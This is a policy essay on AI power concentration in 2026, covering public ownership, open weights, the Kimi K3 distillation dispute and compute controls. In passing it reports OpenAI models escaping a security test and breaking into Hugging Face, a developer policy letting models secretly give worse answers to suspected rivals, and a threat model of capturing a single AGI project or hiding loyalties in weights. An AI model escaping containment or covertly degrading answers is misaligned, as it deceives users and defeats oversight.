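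A tax and a public stake both give the government a share of profits, but a stake in one developer also gives it a reason to favor that developer over its rivals. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each make $40 billion a year in profit and pay 20% of it in tax. If $10 billion of profit moves from A to B because B has a better model, the government collects the same tax as before. If it also owns half of A, its share of A's after-tax profit falls from $16 billion to $12 billion. That loss of $4 billion a year gives the government a financial reason to award A a contract or delay B's next release.

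If the government owned half of every large AI company, as Sanders proposes, it would no longer have a financial reason to favor one of them over another. But it would still lose money whenever a newcomer or a free open-weight model took their customers, so it would have an incentive to protect them from competition. Non-voting shares would keep officials out of the boardroom but wouldn't change this incentive. Giving the shares directly to citizens would reduce it, and would fit the older liberal idea that widely held property disperses power.

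### One national project or several

Hard nationalization could also mean merging the developers into a single national project. A government would find it easier to guard one set of weights against spies than four. The project's researchers would not have to rush to release a model before a domestic rival did, and voters would know whom to hold responsible for its failures.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighed the advantages of merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence and tentatively opposed a merger, largely because a single project would concentrate power. Someone plotting to seize power would need to capture only one organisation, and no rival would have models good enough to detect or resist the plot.

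Having several AI projects instead of one makes some routes to a seizure of power less likely and others more likely. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of falling under the control of a group that wants to seize power. The chance that such a group controls all the best AI is 10% with one project and only 0.1% with three independent projects, but with three, the chance that a group controls at least one of them rises to about 27%. Three projects are therefore much safer than one if the other two can stop a captured project, but more dangerous if a single captured project is enough to seize power. The lead in the rankings kept changing hands in late 2026, which suggests that the leading developers are close enough to restrain one another. That could change if one of them pulled well ahead.

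The calculation also assumes that the projects are independent, and the Anthropic dispute gives a reason to doubt that. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Three companies that had all accepted that clause would provide less protection against the department than three independent companies would.

### A ban on superintelligence

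In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November 2026 that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists.

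In form, a ban is closer to Locke's ideal than the June export order was, because Congress would debate it in public and developers would know about it in advance. If the ban worked, it would also avoid the choice between a private and a public ruler, because neither would have a superintelligence to rule with. But if Reason is right about the definitions, most developers would be breaking the law from the first day, and officials could choose which of them to prosecute with almost as much discretion as if there were no law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

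A ban would also have to cover the government's own laboratories and contractors. Exempting them on national security grounds would give the state the monopoly that classical liberals fear most. Sanders's two proposals are also in tension, because a government that owned half the industry would lose a lot of money by banning its most valuable product.

### When officials and developers want the same thing

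The government and a developer were on opposite sides in the disputes of 2026, but critics on the left and right also worry about what would happen if their interests merged. Thierer rejects "state corporatism" as firmly as socialism, and cites a Cato Institute article that uses the term for the Trump administration's approach to business. Under state corporatism, companies stay privately owned, but officials steer them and share in the gains, and the companies receive favours in return. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants much stricter public control of the industry, has long warned that AI companies use talk of a race with China to win government support and looser rules.

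Cato's writers worry mainly about officials who bully companies and pick winners, while AI Now worries about companies that capture the state. Eucken's account of cartels suggests that both can happen together. AI Now would give public officials more power over the companies, but Cato's writers expect officials to misuse it. Cato would give officials less power, which AI Now expects the companies to exploit.

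The interests of the state and an AI developer could merge without a conspiracy. A developer could accept the clause allowing all lawful uses because it wants the contract, and share its profits with the Treasury because it wants protection from new competitors. Officials could approve its models quickly because their own agencies depend on them. Each decision might be legal and even sensible, but together they would weaken the rivalry that limits the power of both sides.

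Courts would also have fewer chances to intervene. Judge Lin could read Michael's emails and test his memo against the evidence because Anthropic had lost business and sued. A developer that profits from its arrangement with the government has no reason to sue, and the people the government uses the models to watch may never learn enough to sue either.

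## Open weights as a way to spread power

Open weights could protect people who use AI, much as widely owned presses protected writers. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor a government can take it back from all of them, even if the two work together. But criminals can download it too, and nobody can use a copy without chips to run it.

### The case for holding a copy

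A classical liberal can defend open weights in four steps:

1. Someone who has a copy of a model and the hardware to run it needs nobody's permission. The developer cannot withdraw the model, alter it or watch what she does with it.
2. If many people and organisations hold capable models, they can use them to check one another, the government and the developers.
3. A free alternative limits what any seller can charge or demand.
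4. Open weights therefore reduce the arbitrary power of developers and officials at the same time.

The June export order illustrates the first step, since Anthropic could not have withdrawn Fable 5 if customers had been running the model on their own computers. Developers can also misuse their control without a government order. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that allowed its models to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building AI. He objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision.

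*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls a closed developer's promises of privacy and continued access "parchment guarantees". Madison used a similar phrase, "parchment barriers", for constitutional limits that nobody has the means to enforce.

American law also gives the holder of a copy some protection. Kristian Stout works at the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that is generally sceptical of regulation. In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he explains that putting a foreign developer on the government's export blacklist restricts what Americans may send it, but does not stop them downloading its free models. A president who tried to ban the model files under emergency economic powers would face a legal obstacle in the exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the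 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

With open weights, a newspaper investigating a developer could run its own model, which the developer could not switch off. But copies of one model share its flaws. If somebody had hidden a loyalty in the weights, every newspaper, court and opposition party that used the model would rely on an AI with that loyalty. Widespread copying therefore protects people best when they can choose among models from several independent developers.

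The law firm that earns $100 an hour with the leading model illustrates the third step. If it would earn $20 an hour without AI, a monopolist could charge it up to $80. But if an open model lets the firm earn $85 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run, the firm can keep $80 without the leading model, so the leader can charge at most $20. The firm benefits from this limit even if it never downloads the open model.

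Open weights are useful only to people with access to hardware that can run them. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Most people would have to rent such a machine from a cloud company, which could refuse them service by choice or under a government order. They could then move to another host, while users of a closed model can only use hosts its developer allows. Some smaller models can run at home, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. But at the pace METR measured in 2026, a model a year behind the frontier can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as those frontier models can handle.

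### Running a model and building the next one

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks open weights could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A yeoman was a small farmer who owned his land. The comparison is limited because land can produce crops for centuries, while a model soon falls behind if nobody improves it.

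People who download an open model can use it but cannot build a better one without enormous resources. Konwinski puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Nor can people learn from the weights how to repeat the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Alexander and others who objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open expected at the time that AI would consist of clever algorithms, so that anyone who obtained one could become a frontier developer.

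Users can adapt the models they download. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers. A hospital can retrain a model on its own records without asking anyone's permission. But these modifications fit an existing model to particular jobs. The few companies that can train the next generation of models still decide what those models will be like and whether to release them.

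Someone who holds a copy of an open-weight model is free from the developer's power over that model, but depends on the developer's willingness to release the next one. Meta once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny". By August 2025 it had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep its most capable future models behind paywalls. People who had copies of Meta's older models kept them, but could not make Meta release another.

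### The dispute of July and August 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it would release the weights soon. IT之家's *OpenAI战略未来主管批Kimi K3开源* (2026) reports that K3 came first in a ranking of models for building websites, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Four days later, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models.

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Stout's summary of the charge, Moonshot allegedly used a platform designed to avoid detection and Nvidia servers in Thailand that American export rules barred it from using. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said within hours that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions. Anthropic had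 already disclosed that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Copying from Fable probably explains only part of K3's ability. Fable was new in June and the export order took it offline for 18 days, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to copy it before launching K3. Moonshot could have copied earlier Claude models for longer. Dean Ball, who had just joined OpenAI and strongly criticised the release, said that distillation alone could not explain such a good model.

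On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely (full text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The signatories argue that open models strengthen competition, save customers from depending on a single provider and let many researchers look for dangerous flaws. They admit that nobody can recall weights after release, but conclude that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also defend distillation as a common technique and want lawmakers to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

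None of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* in Tom's Hardware. Most stood to gain from cheaper models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft sells cloud computing and software that uses them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, accuses such companies of wanting everyone's products to be free except their own, and quotes a researcher who looked forward to Microsoft releasing the source code of Windows. Google and OpenAI, which do sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

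Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a statement published by the company on 27 July, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals or the Chinese army. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

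In August, the argument moved from Chinese models to the concentration of power. Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm had signed the letter, said on a podcast that Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Baker then said that if AI is dangerous, people can either concentrate it in a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. He preferred to spread it because, he argued, history gives little reason to trust people with absolute power to look after everyone else.

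Amodei replied on X that this was a "false choice". He compared good regulation to a court, which protects vulnerable people better than a mob does, and argued that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people". He also thought AI tends to concentrate power whatever governments do, because the most capable models need so much computation. In his view, open weights help a little but mainly shift power to whoever has the most chips.

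Baker's choice leaves out the option Madison cared about most, giving dangerous powers to several bodies that can stop one another. But Amodei's answer assumes that the institution he wants will behave like a good court. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI czar, expected it to behave more like a licensing office. According to Kahn, Sacks wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to spread, while Sacks's own side considered it "too powerful to centralize". By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which had signed the letter.

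### Whether the owners of chips keep the power

Amodei's point about chips is correct for some uses of AI and much weaker for others. Suppose a developer and a newspaper have the same model, but the developer can run a million copies and the newspaper only 100. If the newspaper needs 50 copies to read every contract the city has signed, the developer's extra copies don't stop it. But if both are searching for the same flaw in a piece of software, the developer can make 10,000 times as many attempts and will probably find it first.

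To get legal advice, check a public budget or write a pamphlet, people mostly need enough AI, not more than their rivals have. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who sided with Baker, had such uses in mind when he argued that societies need AI systems with varied values for the same reason they need varied newspapers. In war and AI research, however, having more AI than the other side matters a great deal. Open weights can therefore protect much everyday liberty while doing little to stop a developer or government from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

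Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, adds that weights are a shrinking part of what makes a product useful. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation from March 2026, he imagined someone releasing a model with two trillion parameters that was better than any other open model. To turn it into something like Claude, he said, users would still need the right software tools, engineers who understood them and perhaps $100,000 of computing a day.

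Open weights are still useful. If many cloud companies can host the same model, they have to compete for its users, which they cannot do if one developer keeps the model to itself. Amodei's argument shows that open weights need to be combined with wide access to chips.

### Attackers and defenders

The most serious objection is that nobody can undo a mistaken release. A developer that discovers a danger in a closed model can add a safeguard or block the customers who are abusing it, but it can do neither with an open model. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China estimate that this takes only a few thousand dollars of computing.

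Open models help both attackers and defenders in hacking. Defenders can look for flaws in their own software before they release it, and a flaw is gone for good once everyone installs the fix. When OpenAI's models escaped from a security test in July and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Hugging Face used the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Stout argues that only cheap local models could protect billions of devices, since few of their owners will pay $200 a month for a frontier subscription.

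Attackers benefit from the delay before everyone installs a fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, could work out how to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser from security fixes that its makers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The House report describes a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

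Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in hacking therefore depends largely on how fast defenders can install security fixes. A browser company with automatic updates may have the advantage, while a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment probably will not, even if both have the same model as the attacker.

Defence looks harder in biology than in software. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials, while protecting people would take years even if everything went well. A software company can send a fix to a million computers overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Giving doctors the same model as the attacker does not remove these delays.

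Alexander is less alarmed, because bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then panic and ban open weights. But he admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI might reach the thousandfold stage before any such warning attack happens.

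He therefore does not want to ban open weights in advance, though he thinks they probably won't last. This position is unusual for someone who worries about AI taking over. Fighting for an early ban would use up political influence that safety advocates need for dangers that give no warning, and open weights might turn out better than he expects. He thinks their benefits are large enough that their supporters deserve a chance to make them work.

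A ban after the first attack would stop later releases, but the model that helped the attacker would still be available. Waiting is reasonable if that model can do only limited damage, which is more plausible for hacking than for pandemics. Mowshowitz also warns that governments might respond to a disaster with mass surveillance, since they could no longer control the models and would have to watch the people using them. In that case, he argues, everybody would have been freer if the model had not been released. Classical liberals should take this possibility seriously, because governments often write emergency laws broadly and keep them after the emergency ends.

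Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a programme that might avoid both outcomes. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, especially those that work without a central authority. His examples include faster vaccine development against pandemics, software whose security a computer can prove mathematically, and better air filtering, which protects a building's occupants from an engineered virus without anyone having to find out who made it.

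Defensive acceleration appeals to liberals because people who can protect themselves have less reason to want a powerful controller watching their neighbours. But somebody has to pay for defences such as air filters, and a building's owner receives only part of the benefit of stopping an epidemic. The defences must also be ready before the weapons are. Buterin himself suggested in 2025 that the world might need a way to cut the available computing power sharply for a year or two in a crisis, so he does not think the defences will always be ready in time.

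Testing before release is a more immediate compromise. AI Frontiers wants open models permitted by default, but accepts that the law could require outside evaluations and a written justification for releasing a frontier model. Amodei also wants mandatory testing. They differ on what should happen after a bad result, because AI Frontiers would leave most release decisions to developers. Amodei praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", and Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a failed test blocked release, Amodei's proposal could therefore nearly ban the most capable open models, though he asks for no ban now. Its effect would depend on whether the law set a clear standard or let officials decide case by case.

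### How far behind open models are

Open models can limit the power of the leading developers only if they are reasonably close in capability to those developers' models. To measure the gap, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored models on a single scale and found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

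Other measurements give larger gaps. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in overall ability between January and May 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking in October. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results may be closer to what users would notice.

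At the pace METR measured, a lag of 93 days means that the best closed model handles tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open model does. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 93 days, the ratio would rise to about 3.2, so the difference in power can grow even when the lag stays the same. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

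A longer gap is better for safety, though it makes open weights a weaker restraint on the leading developers. Alexander assumes that closed models stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to discover a danger and warn everyone before an open model could do the same thing. A gap of 93 days would halve that time. For anyone who wants both restraint and safety, the best case is probably a small gap in general ability and a larger one in hacking and biology. Measurements of hacking ability suggest that the gap there is larger, but the House report describes a case in which an open model caught up faster. It cites an American developer's finding that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months before.

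The gap between open models and the frontier could widen if open developers lost the ability to distill leading models. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier but not past it. If he is right, open models keep up partly because the leading developers sell access to their best models. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would deny it to customers and to the open developers who would have distilled it. Open weights would then be least effective as a check on power when people most needed one.

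### Whether free models end in state ownership

Dean Ball's criticism of Kimi K3 in July was mainly economic. Stout quotes his claims that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism". Ball argues, roughly, that free models push prices down, so investors cannot earn back the cost of training frontier models and stop funding them. The state would then have to provide AI as "digital public infrastructure".

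Stout replied that a cheap product is not communism, since private companies and volunteers supply open-source software without state ownership. The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows does, but companies built Android and most of cloud computing on it and made their money from services and applications. Stout also thinks Ball faces a dilemma. A slightly worse free model does little harm if customers will pay extra for the best one, and if they won't, they have decided that the best model isn't worth the price.

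This dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because it leaves out how long the developer's lead lasts. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until a free model matches it. A developer with a six-month lead makes $6 billion in profit. With a three-month lead it breaks even, and with a two-month lead it loses $2 billion. Customers value the model equally in all three cases, but investors will only fund its development if they expect a long enough lead. If the free model came from distillation, its developer also avoided some of the leader's costs.

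So far, the returns have not disappeared. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, even though open models had been about four months behind for much of that time. Stout adds that closed developers can protect their lead by policing their services, since they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of use long before a regulator could. He thinks banning open models would reward developers for failing to do this.

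OpenAI, Ball's new employer, has an interest in his conclusion, though it signed the open-weights letter a few days later. Ball also held much of this view before he joined. In the March conversation with Lambert, when Hegseth was trying to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, Ball called open weights "the insurance policy" against government control of AI. But he already thought a world in which models became interchangeable would be bleak. He worried that nobody had worked out who would pay for open models, and that a global consortium of governments and pension funds might end up paying, which he called "a socialist outcome". Lambert doubted that companies would keep giving models away to sell their other products once a model cost closer to $1 trillion than to $100 million.

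Even if private investment did fall, state ownership would not have to follow. Frontier models might improve more slowly, and a liberal who fears that one developer will pull far ahead of the rest might welcome that. Ball's argument is strongest as a warning that not all AI can be open-weight if people also want private investors to fund the next generation. Stout would accept that, since he too wants a mix of open and closed models.

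### Reliance on Chinese models

The best open models in 2026 came from China, whose government supports their developers, so American companies that adopt them may be handing power to Beijing rather than dispersing it. The chairmen of two House committees, both Republicans, argued in November that the United States was repeating its mistake with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment Congress later had to spend $5 billion removing. Their report cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning arrangements that make customers reluctant to leave.

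The companies the committees investigated had adopted Chinese models widely. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had used 25 families of them. DoorDash, which signed the July letter, estimated that replacing one of these models would take six months. But neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, and Airbnb ran its copies on servers in the United States. The committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

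A downloaded model also differs from a Huawei radio in that Airbnb can keep using its copy whatever the Chinese government does. Ball told Lambert that foreign governments already worry that an American president might get angry with a country such as Brazil and have the closed American models behind its public services switched off. A Brazilian ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own computers gains some protection against the American government, and the Chinese government can't switch that model off either.

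Beijing's power comes from its influence over future releases. The House report notes that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This weakens one of Stout's arguments. He doubted that Chinese companies could be giving models away to drive out competitors, because a developer that does so has no obvious way to raise prices later. But it can charge for new models once customers have built their systems around its earlier ones.

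Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu compete with one another, but one government could order all of them to stop releasing weights. If it had done so on 3 December, American companies would have kept every Chinese model they had downloaded, and the best source of new open models would have been Amazon. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese model. The loss would be real but limited as long as Amazon or another developer outside China kept releasing models.

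Hidden flaws are harder to limit than the effects of a Chinese ban. A company could respond to a ban by switching to Amazon's next model, but it cannot remove a flaw it doesn't know about. The chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, and that companies adapt and rename the models until nobody knows where they came from. Amodei's proposal to test all capable models, whatever their country of origin, would help here.

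The chairmen's main remedy is a national effort to build American open models that can compete on price and performance. Konwinski wants something similar, a well-funded research commons that universities, companies and the government would support together. If public money paid for most of it, Ball's prediction of state provision would partly come true. Officials could then decide which teams received chips and stop funding a team whose work they disliked. But they could not recall models the team had already released, and anyone with enough hardware could retrain a copy to remove any restrictions the officials had requested.

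## Controls on computing power

Even after a model has been released and cannot be recalled, a government can still decide who has the chips to run it. It can also limit a dominant developer's access to the chips needed to build its next model. Controlling computing power is therefore one of the few practical ways to restrain a developer, but it would also be useful to a government that wanted to rule through AI.

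### Why chips attract regulators

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, set out the main argument for regulating compute. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so the data centre is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspectors can count chips and calculate how much work they can do. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. In 2024, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the type most developers use for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

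Since 2024, large sites have remained easy to see, even in China, but withholding chips has proved difficult. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction of a data centre in Inner Mongolia through satellite images, and dates the opening of one building partly from the movement of its cooling fans and the cars parked outside. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

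Chip counts are also less informative than they were. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Nvidia has more competition too. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

### Who owns the compute

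The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. Much of the new hardware goes to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The gap between countries is just as wide. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. But it has also found that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would by then have less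 than 3% of the largest site's capacity.

The companies that own chips are often not the ones that train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This gives some protection against a dominant developer, because its suppliers could cut off its computing power if it defied a court. But an abusive government could also ruin a developer by intimidating a few suppliers. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic would have worked this way. The protection may not last, since both developers are reportedly interested in buying their own chips (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*).

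### A prize for whoever holds it

Sastry and colleagues accept much of the classical liberal objection to controlling compute, and cite Adam Thierer among those who have made it. The objection runs as follows:

1. Nobody can build frontier AI without large numbers of chips.
2. An office that decides who may have those chips therefore decides who may build frontier AI.
3. Developers, politicians and foreign governments would all gain from controlling that office.
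4. Capturing one office is easier than capturing every company that owns chips.
5. So controls on compute could hand frontier AI to the very people they should restrain.

The fourth premise is less secure than it was. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described control over computation as "fairly widely distributed", but an official who wants to influence most of the world's AI compute now needs to persuade only five companies. Their executives could also abuse this position without an official's help, although the paper reported no sign that they had done so for political ends. But the companies compete, and none can stop the other four from serving a customer, whereas a licensing office could forbid all five to do so.

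The danger of such an office would depend on what the law lets it decide. Governments have five main tools, listed here roughly from least to most official discretion: reporting thresholds, export controls on chips, customer checks by cloud companies, licences to train, and controls built into the chips.

### Reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold requires developers to tell the government about any model whose training takes more than a certain number of calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations used in training as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of words in the training data. For each token, training takes about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula includes only those.

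Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold this model exceeds by 20%. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks above 10^25 operations, which both versions far exceed.

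A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. First, training runs get bigger, so the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. After two years at that rate, a threshold that began at the frontier would cover models trained with 4% of the frontier's compute. Second, better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds in a year, a developer could match the first model in the example with 4 × 10^25 operations and not have to report it. Distillation has a similar effect, because copying a stronger model takes much less compute than training from scratch.

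Someone therefore has to keep changing the threshold, and whoever does gains discretion. California's law has a state department recommend changes every year but leaves the decision to the legislature. The EU lets the European Commission make the changes itself. The Commission can act faster, but a classical liberal would prefer California's arrangement as long as the legislature does act.

Even so, reporting thresholds are the safest of the five tools. The regulator gains information but no power to refuse permission, and a developer accused of hiding a model can defend itself in court with its own records. The thresholds affect few companies. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough chips for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, which is more than any university laboratory can afford. A hostile government would learn which companies to pressure, but it would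 need another law to stop them.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it generally let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries until 19 November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted renting too. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

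The rule's threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about how fast these chips run in practice, 760 would take 14 years to perform 10^26 operations. The department may have set the threshold this low because a customer can combine many small rentals. It also counts linked data centres together. But the low threshold lets officials make decisions about customers far smaller than any frontier developer.

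The Commerce Department gains most from this tool, followed by American cloud companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for permission to buy chips that an American competitor can install in the same city. Malaysia has a smuggling problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Exempting buyers based on where they are headquartered is a crude way to deal with smuggling, and it gives American companies the kind of privilege that Eucken's cartels sought.

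Companies that object can apply for a licence or send comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. Foreign buyers also cannot vote in American elections. A hostile administration could reward governments that flattered it and withhold chips from those that did not. It could also extend the controls from chips to models, as officials did in June when they ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

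Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from officials. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. The administration allows sales of the older H200 chip case by case. A ban is harsher than a licensing system, but it applies to every seller, and nobody can win an exception by pleasing the president.

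### Whether chip controls work

Dario Amodei supports these controls because he fears a government more than any company. In the July statement that Anthropic published, he said his main worry was that China or another authoritarian state might build more capable models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people more deeply. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the state's army and secret police. Amodei argued that China makes too few chips to build such a model on its own, so the most direct way to prevent it is to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from their having fewer chips, but classical liberals still have to take the argument seriously because it concerns an unchecked state.

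Kristian Stout thinks China is learning to do without American suppliers because of the controls. According to a study he relies on, the 2007 "China Rule", an earlier set of American export restrictions, reduced imports of the restricted goods in the short term but also led the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents in the same technologies. He concludes that controls at best delay China. He adds that Chinese companies are switching from Nvidia to domestic chips, and that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has plenty of electricity.

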